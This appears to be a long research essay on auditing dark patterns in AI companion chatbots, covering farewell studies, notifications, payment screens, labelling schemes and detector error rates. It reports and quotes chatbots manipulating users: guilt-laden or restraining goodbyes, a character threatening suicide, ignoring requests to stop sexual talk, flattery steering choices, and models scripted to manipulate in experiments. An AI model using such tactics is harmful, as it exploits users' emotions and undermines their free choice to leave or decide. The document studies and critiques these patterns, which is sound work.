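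In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) proposed a way to measure a related problem they call turn amplification, in which a conversation continues past the point where the user's first question should have been fully answered. The test begins with a question from an existing benchmark. After each reply, a second language model judges whether the chatbot has addressed every part of the question, correctly or not. If it hasn't, the second model also writes the user's next message, and this continues until the chatbot completes the answer or the conversation reaches a limit. The score is the number of turns the chatbot took.

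Turn amplification was rare under normal conditions. Four openly available models averaged between 1.0 and 1.1 turns on both general requests and school-level maths problems. The models were fairly small and the questions needed little clarification, so the result may not apply to a commercial companion.

The measure also stops counting as soon as the chatbot has answered, so it misses the coaxing after the answer that the companion users described. A model that answers in full and then offers another topic to keep the user talking gets a perfect score. To detect this as well as stalling before the answer, an auditor would have to let the conversation continue and record how each reply ends. Even then, the test only works when the user asks a question that can be fully answered, so it wouldn't cover someone talking about their day.

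### Time away from the app

Companion apps have borrowed "playing by appointment" from games. In 2013, game design researchers José Zagal, Staffan Björk and Chris Lewis described it as making people play on the game's schedule instead of their own. In FarmVille, for instance, crops withered if players didn't come back in time to harvest them, so players lost something by staying away even when they didn't want to play.

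Replika, Linky and Paradot all give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Joshi and colleagues also found a "streak" on Replika that rewards people for logging in every day for a week. To audit these rewards with TADP, the auditor needs to do little more than return at set times, as Rauh and colleagues did. Their 25-hour gap was just long enough to see a daily reward renew.

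Rauh and colleagues concluded that all five apps used playing by appointment, but for HiWaifu and Nomi this depends on a looser definition. They counted notifications and expressions of worry about the user's absence, even where the app had no daily reward. A message like "I was worried about you" may well bring someone back, but it doesn't set a time to return or take anything away from users who stay away. "Nagging" or "emotional appeal" would be more accurate, and the choice of label changes the count of apps using each pattern.

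Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and often left it unclear whether they came from AI characters or human users. Turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens, while Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning notifications on. An ordinary task flow can cover all of this, including the difference in effort between accepting and refusing notifications.

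But the wording of a notification can depend on earlier conversations. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had told her companion about her boyfriend. When she travelled to his city, her phone showed messages from the companion such as "why are you with a person and not me right now?" A tester using a new account without that chat history would never receive such a message. The auditor can count and time notifications with the existing method, but needs a realistic chat history to find out how they might be worded.

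### Payment

The dark patterns in the five-app audit mainly concerned payment. Lopsided presentation made up 53 of the 100 choice-architecture annotations, and about two thirds of those involved buttons, such as a large one to subscribe and a small "X" to decline. Every app also used its own currency, which makes real spending harder to track and can leave people with a leftover balance they can use only by coming back.

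The order of the screens mattered too. All five apps sometimes revealed that a feature cost money only after the user had started using it. Paradot told users that their companion was forming memories, let them click through to see the memories, and then showed an offer to upgrade. As with Amazon's late disclosure of its terms, the problem is the timing, so the auditor needs to know the sequence. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription page, so users would probably see the sales offer each time they collected the reward. TADP records this kind of co-occurrence well. The audit didn't test whether people who collected the reward were more likely to subscribe.

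Some sales tactics combine interface elements with what the chatbot says. Joshi and colleagues cite a complaint that Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user couldn't open them, the character said "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". The blurred picture is a familiar teaser, but the word "together" makes the purchase sound like a step in the relationship. A wireframe can show both if the auditor copies the message as well as the button.

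A participant in the interview study said that her companion, on an app called BIMOBIMO, would get angry during arguments and block her, and she had to win him back. Arguing quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. Quarrels are plausible behaviour for a fictional boyfriend, and daily limits are a normal way to sell subscriptions, but the combination meant that she sometimes had to pay to make up with him.

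This could be a sequence-only pattern, but the only evidence is one person's account, which doesn't show that the company timed the arguments. An auditor could test for that by holding many similar conversations and checking whether quarrels become more likely as the free messages run out. An increase would be strong evidence of a problem with the system. Even without one, the company may still be profiting from accidental timing, since the user pays in both cases.

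### Saying goodbye

Dark patterns at the end of a session can also appear in the interface. ChatGPT sometimes interrupts a long conversation to suggest a break, but Joshi and colleagues noticed that "keep chatting" was a large black button, while the alternative was small plain text reading "This was helpful", which doesn't indicate that it leads out of the conversation. This is interface interference, which is odd in a feature meant to help people stop.

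The best evidence on the conversational version comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues. According to Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas chose the farewell because it clearly shows that someone wants to leave. An auditor therefore doesn't have to guess what the user wants, as is usually necessary in the rest of the conversation.

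The researchers tested six popular apps. In each conversation, they exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two people coded the replies independently and agreed almost every time. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's, and none of those from Flourish, a wellness app.

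The study's headline figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, it would be 31%. Flourish's zero is arguably the more useful result, because it shows that a companion app can let users leave. It also suggests that the behaviour depends on the developer's choices, although one app is weak evidence for that.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics in an experiment. 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant sent a goodbye, received a randomly assigned reply, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how often the apps used each tactic and how long people stayed in the experiment.

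| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
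| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on regardless | 3% | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

The paper reports that manipulative farewells increased engagement "up to 14x", a figure that news coverage often repeats. It presumably refers to the number of messages. People sent an average of only 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye, so at least three quarters of them sent none, and almost any increase is a large multiple of that baseline. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, from 16 seconds to 98, which is a real but small effect from one sentence.

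*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found that the hint of "one more thing" kept people in the conversation through curiosity, while the other tactics often made them angry. Angry people wrote back to object, which added messages but not much time. The team also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative goodbye. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite. One person reassured the companion that it had "been more than enough".

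One weakness of the set-up is that the participants were paid volunteers and the researchers told them when to say goodbye, so nobody had decided to leave for reasons of their own. But they had finished the required part of the task and had little obvious reason to linger, and the neutral group left almost at once. The comparison between replies is sound, but it is much less certain how long the same replies would keep someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year from leaving.

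A follow-up with 1,160 people compared goodbyes after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. The "one more thing" reply worked about equally well after both. In the terms used for the Iliad Flow, it is a single-step pattern that needs no build-up. Guilt had no measurable effect in these short relationships, but the researchers allow that its effect might differ in longer or more intimate ones.

Auditors can't rely on complaints to find the most effective tactics. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange and rated the fictional company behind it. Restraint and emotional neglect made them considerably more inclined to stop using the app, warn others and hold the company liable. The hint of "one more thing" had no significant effect on any of these, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*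 adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat when they perceive manipulative intent, so noticing it offers some protection.

In the researchers' preliminary study of three apps, slightly under a quarter of users announced that they were leaving. The others stopped chatting without saying so, and an app can reach them only through a later notification. An audit of farewells therefore covers only one of several ways people leave, and probably not the most common one.

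### Cancelling

To cancel, users go back to the app's screens. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu lacked clear information about how to unsubscribe. An auditor can examine the search for this information in the same way as the search for Amazon's "End Membership" button. The task flow should also include deleting the account and its data, which may take a separate process.

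The same team told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika asked why the user wanted to cancel, and Linky asked "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but walked away in the end. Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression, which may have been a malfunction.

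These replies resemble the first page of the Iliad Flow, where Amazon reminded customers of everything they had enjoyed. Customers had to get past that page to cancel, but a companion user who goes straight to the settings menu may never see the character's plea. Telling the character they are leaving doesn't end the contract. The auditor therefore has to follow both the formal cancellation and the goodbye that some people feel they owe the companion first.

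The social exit can be the harder of the two. One participant in the interview study had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her think "Maybe I shouldn't delete the app". When another participant tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. The threat frightened her even though she knew the character wasn't a real person. Michal Luria, who co-wrote the 37-pattern taxonomy, told Karpas that almost all users realise they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this doesn't change how they respond.

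### What if the user wanted a sad goodbye?

Someone who sets up an AI girlfriend presumably doesn't want an impersonal goodbye. Romance is a large part of the market. An earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika users had romantic relationships with their companions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Rauh and colleagues searched app-store reviews and found comments about human-like behaviour more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. If people have chosen a character that says it misses them, it seems patronising to call that behaviour a dark pattern.

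The farewell study is more open to this objection than it appears. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers tested popular characters, some of which may be popular because they are dramatic. The two apps with the most manipulative farewells are in this group. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. A company is responsible for what it allows on its service, but it is a stretch to say that the company designed that line to improve retention.

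Still, asking for a romantic partner doesn't mean agreeing to everything the partner might do. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who had chosen romance, told her companion that she disliked how it turned every topic to sex. It said this was part of its nature and carried on. Another, who had also chosen romance, told hers to stop, and it apologised and then did it again. On Replika, the farewell researchers created a new profile for every conversation, and almost a third of the app's replies to goodbyes were manipulative after only four exchanges. Nobody had yet had a chance to ask for clinginess, so those replies came from the product's defaults.

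The objection does rule out treating sadness alone as a dark pattern. "I'll miss you, sleep well" is sad, but it leaves the user free to go and doesn't mislead them beyond the fiction they signed up for. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is cheerful, yet it kept people in the conversation longer than anything else in the experiment. The auditor should check how the reply affects the user's exit and whether the companion stops when told to. Joshi and colleagues recommend making simulated emotion opt-in. If a company did that and the switch worked, the claim that users had asked for a sad goodbye would be much more convincing.

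### Which stages need little change

An auditor can apply TADP almost unchanged to sign-up, payment, notification settings and formal cancellation. These stages have stable screens, and the ontology already covers most of the problems that occur in them. TADP would even improve on the five-app audit here, because it would show which patterns occur together and in what order. The auditor would only need to plan return visits to the app on later days and record any messages that accompany the buttons.

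Farewells need one substantial change, which is repetition. A page normally looks the same on a second visit, but a companion's reply may not. If a share p of an app's farewells are manipulative, and the replies are independent of one another, the chance that n test goodbyes all look harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 31%, a single goodbye to Replika would draw no manipulative reply about two times in three. A tester would need 9 goodbyes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply, and 21 on Chai, where p is 13.5%. The five replies that Rauh and colleagues received when they threatened to unsubscribe show that pleas to stay occur, but one message per app is far too few to rank the apps or to conclude that any of them avoids such pleas. Testing the wording of notifications also requires repeated samples, and the tester needs a believable history as well.

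TADP needs the most work in the middle of the conversation. At a goodbye, the auditor has a clear moment to examine and a good idea of what the user wants. The middle may run for hundreds of turns with no page breaks, menu or agreed task, so the auditor has to decide what counts as a step before drawing a task flow.

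## Dividing a conversation into steps and labelling them

Web pages have clear boundaries, so Gray and colleagues didn't have to decide where the first page of the Iliad Flow ended, and Purohit and colleagues could number the kiosk's 12 screens. A conversation has only messages, and an auditor can treat each message, each exchange, or everything said about one topic as a step. This choice limits which patterns the auditor can find.

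### Turns, sessions and months of use

The obvious way to adapt a page-based audit to conversations is to replace the page with a turn, the path between pages with a session, and the whole service with months of use, and to change the drawings to match.

| TADP level | Replacement | What the auditor draws | A pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a page | One turn by the chatbot, read with the message it answers | A transcript with notes beside the words that produce each pattern | A promise of secrecy that the company doesn't keep |
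| Between pages | A session | A timeline of turns, with bars to show how long each pattern lasts | A new question after every attempt to leave |
| Whole service | Months of use | A calendar of sessions, notifications and payments, with the systems behind them underneath | More messages about missing the user as the subscription comes up for renewal |

Turns are the easiest of these to work with because message boundaries are clear, but they vary greatly in length. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on the same scenarios, and GPT-5.4's replies were on average more than four times as long as Llama 4 Maverick's. A long reply has room for more patterns, so counting patterns per turn makes wordier models look worse. The auditor can reduce this problem by marking the exact words that produce each pattern and reporting reply lengths.

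Sessions fit less well because, unlike a customer cancelling Prime, someone who chats for two hours may have several aims. They may ask for a recipe, complain about their boss and try three times to say goodnight. The auditor therefore needs a smaller unit, the stretch of turns in which the user pursues one aim. It starts with the message that first expresses the aim and ends when the user achieves it or gives up. A farewell, for example, runs from the first goodbye until the user leaves. This unit is much closer to a task flow than a whole session is. However, the auditor has to infer the aim, and a person chatting for company may not have one, in which case the session is probably the best unit available.

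Auditors often lack the data for the longer units. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chat histories donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Only 63 of the 130 users had usable timestamps, which are needed to reliably tell where one session ends and the next begins. Among those 63, the median history covered two sessions and 0.1 days. A few much longer histories raised the average to 92 days.

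Matching TADP's top level to months of use is the weakest part of the translation, because that level covers how the whole service is built rather than how long someone uses it. A hidden default, for example, can affect a user within a minute. An auditor of a companion app therefore needs both a long record of the conversation and a service blueprint. Suppose a companion turns cold in the third month. The record would show when this happened, but the auditor would need to know about the systems behind the chat to find out whether the company had changed the model, the memory or the persona.

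### What replaces the button

On a screen, the source of a dark pattern is often a button. In a conversation it is usually a piece of text, but it can also be the timing of a message or something the chatbot leaves out.

| Element | What the auditor records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Words that flatter the user or favour one option | Several warm sentences about one hotel and a single flat one about its rival |
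| Questions | What the chatbot asks, and whether the task requires an answer | A new question in reply to a goodbye |
| Claims about feelings or experience | First-person claims that can't be true of a program | "I still remember the smell of the bread" |
| Topic changes | Who raised the new topic, and whether the chatbot signalled the change | Something the user never asked about, presented as part of the answer |
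| Timing | The turn number, the time of day and what had just happened | A quarrel as the free messages run out |
| Omissions | What the user asked for, and how many turns passed without it | No clear answer to a yes-or-no question for two turns running |

The hotels, the bread and the unrequested topic come from an experiment by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*. They instructed a chatbot to use particular dark patterns at fixed points. Two people then read a random sample of its turns without knowing which ones contained a planned pattern. Both identified all 12 of the sampled turns with harmful advice. One identified five of the eight topic changes, and the other identified seven.

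These are small numbers, but topic changes may be harder to judge because the readers saw each reply with only one earlier message, which isn't enough to establish that the user had never raised the topic. The auditor can judge wording from the reply alone, but needs more of the conversation to judge topic changes and omissions, and timestamps to judge some kinds of timing, such as whether a message about loneliness arrived at two in the morning.

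### Four ways of labelling

Researchers have used several units for labelling conversations. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) labelled single replies, while the other three studies used short dialogues, live exchanges and the user's side of the conversation.

| Study | What gets a label | Material | Who labels it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | One reply to one prompt | 660 prompts, 14 models, six categories | Three language models, which the team compared with people | Dark patterns in 48% of replies |
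| Yue and colleagues | A dialogue of four turns | 1,000 scenarios, 13 models, 15 strategies | One language model, which the team compared with people | Four models scored above 30 out of 150 on average |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Each exchange, as it happens | 150 people, 28 chatbot turns each, five categories | One language model | The labels matched the script about 80% of the time |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Each turn by the user | 114 donated transcripts, 14 behaviours, 35 kinds of harm | Three to five people per transcript | Behaviours in 63.2% of transcripts and 9.8% of user turns |

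Kran and colleagues wrote prompts designed to elicit dark patterns, used language models to produce more of them, and took one reply per prompt from each model. The 48% figure therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary replies contain a dark pattern. In the "user retention" prompts, for instance, the user asks for friendship. When one user asked to talk every day, Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted, and this kind of warmth counted as a dark pattern. Across all the retention prompts, 97% of that model's replies got the label. These replies may well encourage people to come back, but none of the users was trying to leave.

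The result also depends on which model judges the replies. The published average of 48% matches the labels from GPT-4o, the strictest of the three judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 43% of the same replies as containing dark patterns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 32%. For user retention alone, the figure ranged from 49% to 77% across the three judges. The judges' labels closely matched those of human annotators for harmful content but much less so for "sneaking", which here means changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.90 for harmful content and between 0.42 and 0.56 for sneaking.

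Some of the categories fit this kind of audit poorly. A model that writes an essay promoting starvation diets at the user's request does something harmful, but it's hard to see what the provider gains. Kran and colleagues also treat nagging as covered by user retention, although nagging involves repetition across turns, which a single reply can't show. They left out confirmshaming because chatbots rarely use that kind of emotional manipulation. This may have been true of the general models they tested, but the farewell study found guilt and neediness in several companion apps. The newest of the 14 models dates from mid-2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The categories have lasted longer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues adopted five of the six, but they define "sneaking" as introducing a topic the user didn't ask for, so the two studies' figures for it aren't comparable.

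Yue and colleagues' method is the closest of the four to a temporal audit. Their judge, GPT-4o, had to list the strategies in each turn and then quote the evidence before scoring the dialogue from 0 to 10 on each strategy. In the resulting timeline, blurring definitions and reinforcing the user's mistaken beliefs were more common early on, invented facts and false authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence towards the end. Yue and colleagues interpret this as a staged progression in which the model first takes control of how the user sees the problem and applies emotional pressure last.

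Four turns are little evidence for that conclusion, and the set-up encouraged manipulation. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's vulnerabilities, and had to plan how to reach the goal in writing before replying. The scores therefore reflect how models follow such instructions more than how they behave without them. In a follow-up, when the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its average score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03.

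The judge was also primed to score above zero. It read the models' private planning as well as their replies, and its instructions warned against giving a zero lightly, even when the only sign was one extra sympathetic sentence. After the researchers adjusted for how harshly each person marked, the judge's scores correlated at 0.459 with human scores, so one explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other. This is enough to detect large differences between models, but too little to rely on the score of any single dialogue.

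Nguyen and colleagues labelled the user's turns rather than the chatbot's. Their codes describe signs of overreliance on a companion, such as asking it to decide whether the user's feelings are justified or saying that it alone can meet the user's needs. Annotators found at least one such sign in 72 of the 114 transcripts, but in only 1,243 of 12,726 user turns (about 10%). Five transcripts contained 60.7% of those turns. An audit should report both the share of conversations and the share of turns, because each alone gives a different impression of how common overreliance is. It should also say how concentrated the labels are.

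The researchers recorded harm separately from the 14 behaviours and found it in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. This is useful because one of those behaviours, telling a chatbot about your private life, is often harmless. But to establish a dark pattern, auditors also need to label the chatbot's turns. If a user says "I don't need anyone else", the auditor has to check whether the companion encouraged the idea, challenged it or had nothing to do with it.

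The team also removed 41 of the original 155 transcripts because they contained only role-play, where a character's words may not reflect the user's feelings. This was sensible for a study of users' reliance. An audit of a companion app can't exclude role-play, because it is a large part of the product and a fictional character can still interfere with a user's real decision to log off.

### Why users' reports are weak evidence

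Auditors could try to avoid much of this work by asking users to report manipulation when they see it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested how often people do. In their study, 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation about social media. The chatbot had instructions to include a dark pattern in ten of its 28 turns, and each of those ten led to a decision. Participants could click a flag beside any message.

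Of the 150 participants, 120 flagged none of the planned dark patterns. Participants who had read a briefing on the five categories did somewhat better, but still flagged only about 10% of the planned patterns. In the human check of the transcripts, each reader found a dark pattern in 88% of the sampled turns that were supposed to contain one, so the low number of flags can't mainly be due to dark patterns missing from the conversations.

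Some participants also saw warnings from a cartoon dog, which barked when the detector found a dark pattern, named the suspected category and asked a question to prompt reflection. People who could dismiss the warning followed the chatbot's steering in 53.7% of decisions, compared with 71.7% in the group with no help. The difference was particularly large for one hotel choice, where the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its rival. Half of the group with no help chose that hotel, but only 13% of those with dismissible warnings did.

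Yet people who saw warnings flagged 4.3% of messages, barely more than the 3.7% flagged by people who didn't, and they didn't report noticing more dark patterns afterwards. If the auditor had relied on flags, the two groups would have looked almost identical. People may have seen no point in flagging a message that a warning had already marked. This would explain the low number of flags in the group with warnings, but not in the group without them.

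Requiring people to write a reply to the warning didn't help. Their compliance rate was 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from the rates in the group without warnings or the group that could dismiss them.

Flag rates are also a poor measure of which patterns matter. Participants flagged flattery only 4% of the time, but accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with it. They flagged claims of human experience at the highest rate, 14%, but still accepted 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them.

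Nobody received the same suggestions without the dark patterns, and some of the suggestions may have been good, so the 71.7% compliance figure isn't the share of decisions that the dark patterns changed. The warnings may also have made people more sceptical of the chatbot in general. Even so, a lack of user reports is very weak evidence about whether a problem exists.

### False alarms in long conversations

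Automatic detectors can read every turn, but their errors add up. Suppose a detector is wrong on only 1% of harmless turns, and an auditor runs it on a conversation with 400 harmless turns by the chatbot. The expected number of false alarms is

400 × 0.01 = 4

If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

A chatbot that did nothing wrong would therefore be flagged at least once in 98% of such conversations, compared with just under 10% of ten-turn conversations. If an audit reports the share of conversations with at least one dark pattern, the app with the longest conversations will look worst, even if its chatbot behaves exactly like the others. This bias is especially awkward when the concern is that companies are prolonging conversations.

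An error rate of 1% is also optimistic. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose their detector from nine candidates because it matched the script on 92% of test turns, but in the experiment it matched on about 80%. It raised between four and five alarms per person on the 18 turns that had no planned dark pattern, or about one in four. Most of those alarms were probably false, because the human readers each found a dark pattern in only 2% of such turns. Some may have been correct, since a chatbot can flatter someone without instructions to do so. At a rate of one alarm per four turns, a conversation of 400 harmless turns would produce about a hundred alarms.

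The 98% figure assumes that turns are independent, which isn't quite right. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, examined 202 chatbot conversations and found that labels for manipulative behaviour tended to persist from one turn to the next. The median correlation between neighbouring turns was between 0.16 and 0.35, depending on the label. A detector's mistakes may cluster too, for instance if it keeps misreading a running joke. If they always came in runs of four, the auditor would still expect four false alarms per conversation, but the chance of at least one would fall to about 63%.

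Clustering also means that 400 turns from one conversation provide weaker evidence than 400 turns from different conversations. Schessl re-examined 65 statistical links between manipulation labels and text features that looked significant when every turn counted as an independent observation. When the analysis accounted for the dependence between turns and the differences between conversations, 46.2% of the links were no longer significant. The exact share may not apply elsewhere, because the conversations came from four German speakers, one of whom supplied 79% of the material. An auditor comparing two apps should still calculate uncertainty from the number of conversations, or preferably the number of users, instead of the number of turns.

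Rare patterns are even harder to detect. Nguyen and colleagues tested their automatic detectors on sets with one positive turn for every four negative ones, and at least one version performed satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours. In the full set of conversations, however, claims that the companion alone could meet the user's needs occurred in only 16 of the 12,726 user turns. If a hypothetical detector caught 90% of these claims and wrongly flagged 5% of other turns, about 82% of its alarms would be correct on the test sets. On the full set, it would raise around 14 correct alarms and 636 false ones, so only about 2% would be correct. The researchers warn against reading their results as estimates of precision in real use.

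A detector like this can still save time by narrowing thousands of turns to a few hundred for people to read, but the auditor can't publish the number of alarms as the number of dark patterns.

### Patterns that disappear in the total

Even a detector that judged every turn correctly in isolation would miss some of the patterns a temporal audit is meant to find. Suppose a user says four times in one evening that they should go to sleep. The companion first asks when tomorrow's interview is, then offers to practise one answer, then checks that the alarm is set, and finally asks whether the user's sister ever called back. Each reply is considerate, and an annotator who saw only the message before it might reasonably leave it unlabelled, which would bring the total to zero. Yet the user has tried to leave four times and met a new question each time, much like a customer clicking through the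 three polite cancellation pages.

The problem is partly mathematical. Write xₜ = 1 if turn t contains a dark pattern and xₜ = 0 if it doesn't. The total for the conversation is

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

and this stays the same if someone shuffles the turns. No measure based only on the total can distinguish a compliment that softens the user up for a sales offer from a compliment after they have already declined it. Omissions are worse, because there may be no turn to label. If a companion spends six months listening to a lonely user and never suggests calling a friend, the problem isn't in any particular message.

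Nguyen and colleagues ran into this limit with "compulsive return", a code for users who keep coming back even when they want to stop. Their annotators assigned it once in the dataset, and none of the automatic detectors recognised it. The researchers point out that identifying this behaviour requires evidence from several sessions. The results therefore provide almost no evidence of how common it is.

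Auditors can address this by adding labels that cover several turns and state what has to happen in them. Yue and colleagues already define two of their strategies this way. "Obfuscation" can apply when the model avoids a clear answer for at least two turns in a row, and "doubling down" requires that the user has first pointed out a mistake. For farewells, an auditor could define a pattern as two or more new questions or topics after the user has said they are leaving. The auditor would record the first and last turns and quote the words that met each condition, so that a second person could check the label. The threshold of two is a matter of judgement, as is the number of pages that makes a cancellation process too long.

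With many conversations, the auditor can also plot how often a behaviour occurs at each point in the conversation. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compares language models with people in this way, testing separately whether the overall level of a behaviour differs and whether its curve over the conversation has a different shape. For redirecting the user to other people, GPT-4.1's overall level in one set of conversations was only 0.015 below the human baseline, but the shape of its curve was significantly different. An auditor who looked only at totals would have found almost no difference.

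Such curves usually start at the first message, which is the wrong point for some patterns. At turn 50, one user may be in the middle of a conversation while another is trying to say goodnight for the third time, and averaging the two would hide what happens at goodbyes. For farewells, the auditor should count from the first goodbye instead. This also compares replies to users in roughly the same situation, which matters because a chatbot may respond differently to someone who is tired or upset.

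## Conversational state: when each reply depends on what came before

A customer who pressed "Continue to Cancel" on page 1 of the Iliad Flow went to page 2. Their earlier purchases changed the totals on the page but not the route, so the process fits in a small diagram. A chatbot's next reply depends on the entire conversation so far, so an auditor can't diagram the possible routes the same way.

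### Fixed flows and response policies

For a cancellation process, one rule covers every move:

next page = f(current page, click)

An auditor who tries each button on each page has found all the routes. For a chat, let u₁, u₂ and so on be the user's messages, and y₁, y₂ and so on the replies. When the user has just sent message t, the conversational state is

sₜ = (system prompt, stored memory, u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, …, uₜ)

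and the software draws its reply from the response policy π:

yₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

The symbol "~" means "drawn at random from", and the dot stands for every reply the model could give. The reply and the user's next message become part of the next state. Amazon wrote all of its cancellation pages, whereas users write about half the messages in a conversation.

Because each reply depends on what came before, an auditor cannot check every possible conversation. Even if the auditor ignores exact wording and sorts messages into just five kinds for the user and seven for the chatbot, each exchange can go 35 ways, and ten exchanges can go 35¹⁰ ways, or about 2.8 quadrillion. Most of these sequences will never occur, but the auditor can still only sample from them.

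Replies vary more between repeated runs in some states than in others. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues regenerated two replies five times each. Claude Opus 4.5 took the same position every time. When a user described suicide in metaphors, Grok 4.1 Fast affirmed the idea four times and hedged once.

A chatbot can give opposite answers to the same message depending on the conversation before it. The researchers gave five models a 116-message conversation in which a fictional user, Lee, came to believe that reality is a simulation, then added a test message. When they asked GPT-4o about consciousness with no earlier conversation, it denied being conscious. After the full history, it called itself "an emergent mind". An auditor who tested the message only without the history would have recorded the denial and missed the later claim.

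A reply's effect also depends on the conversation before it. "You know yourself best" is ordinary encouragement to a user choosing a haircut, but it is dangerous to a user who said twenty messages earlier that they were going to stop taking their mood stabiliser. An annotator who reads only the last few messages would give both replies the same label.

### Estimating response policies from real conversations

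Auditors can't list every route, but they can estimate how likely each kind of reply is in each kind of situation. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, using about 47,000 turns of real conversation: 14,386 with GPT-4.1, 6,304 with Character.AI and 26,492 with Replika. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions and had a minimal system prompt. Character.AI and Replika users donated the other transcripts.

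The researchers reduced each user message to one of five states.

| User state | Example | Share of user turns |
|---|---|---|
| Distress with an outside cause | The family cat has died | 19% |
| Distress from within | The user can't shake off a feeling of anxiety | 5% |
| Seeking help | The user asks how to deal with strict parents | 7% |
| Expressing a significant belief | The user says that the history taught in schools is invented | 2% |
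| Not vulnerable | The user asks how to roast sunflower seeds | 67% |

They sorted the chatbots' replies into seven types.

| Reply type | Example | Share of chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary, pushback or referral | Suggests seeing a mental health professional | 2% |
| Relational caring | Promises to stay by the user's side | 6% |
| Functional support | Recommends a breathing exercise | 15% |
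| Follow-up question | Asks what brought the feelings on | 18% |
| Emotional validation | Says that the situation sounds exhausting | 11% |
| Belief agreement | Agrees that society has abandoned its values | 2% |
| Other | Offers a trivia question | 46% |

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each message after reading up to four earlier ones. The researchers then estimated the policies with inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer sets the rewards and a program learns how to behave. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. It works as follows:

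1. Write each conversation as a series of pairs, each consisting of a user state s and the chatbot's reply type a.
2. Count how often each state follows each pair. This gives P(s′ | s, a), for example the probability that a distressed user is still distressed after a follow-up question.
3. Assign every pair a reward R(s, a), which is only a guess at first. Its long-run value Q adds the value V of the states that tend to come next, at a small discount: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + 0.95 × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).
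4. Turn the values into probabilities, with π(a | s) proportional to exp Q(s, a). If a question has a value one unit higher than advice in some state, the chatbot is about 2.7 times as likely to ask the question.
5. Compare these probabilities with the transcripts, and adjust the rewards until they match as closely as possible.
6. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the conversations, to see how far the result depends on a few of them.

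The rewards are a device for calculation, so a high reward for Replika's questions doesn't mean that its developers rewarded questions in training, and Chu and colleagues don't claim that they did. The method predicted replies about as well as smoothed counts of how often each reply type followed each state, and did better mainly where data were scarce. An auditor with plenty of transcripts could therefore use the counts instead.

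A bigger limitation is that "state" here means only the category of the user's latest message. When the researchers added the type of the chatbot's previous reply, a simple model's accuracy in predicting the next reply type rose by 5 to 18 percentage points. These policies are useful summaries, but they leave out much of the history that makes conversations hard to audit.

### What the study found, and how far to trust it

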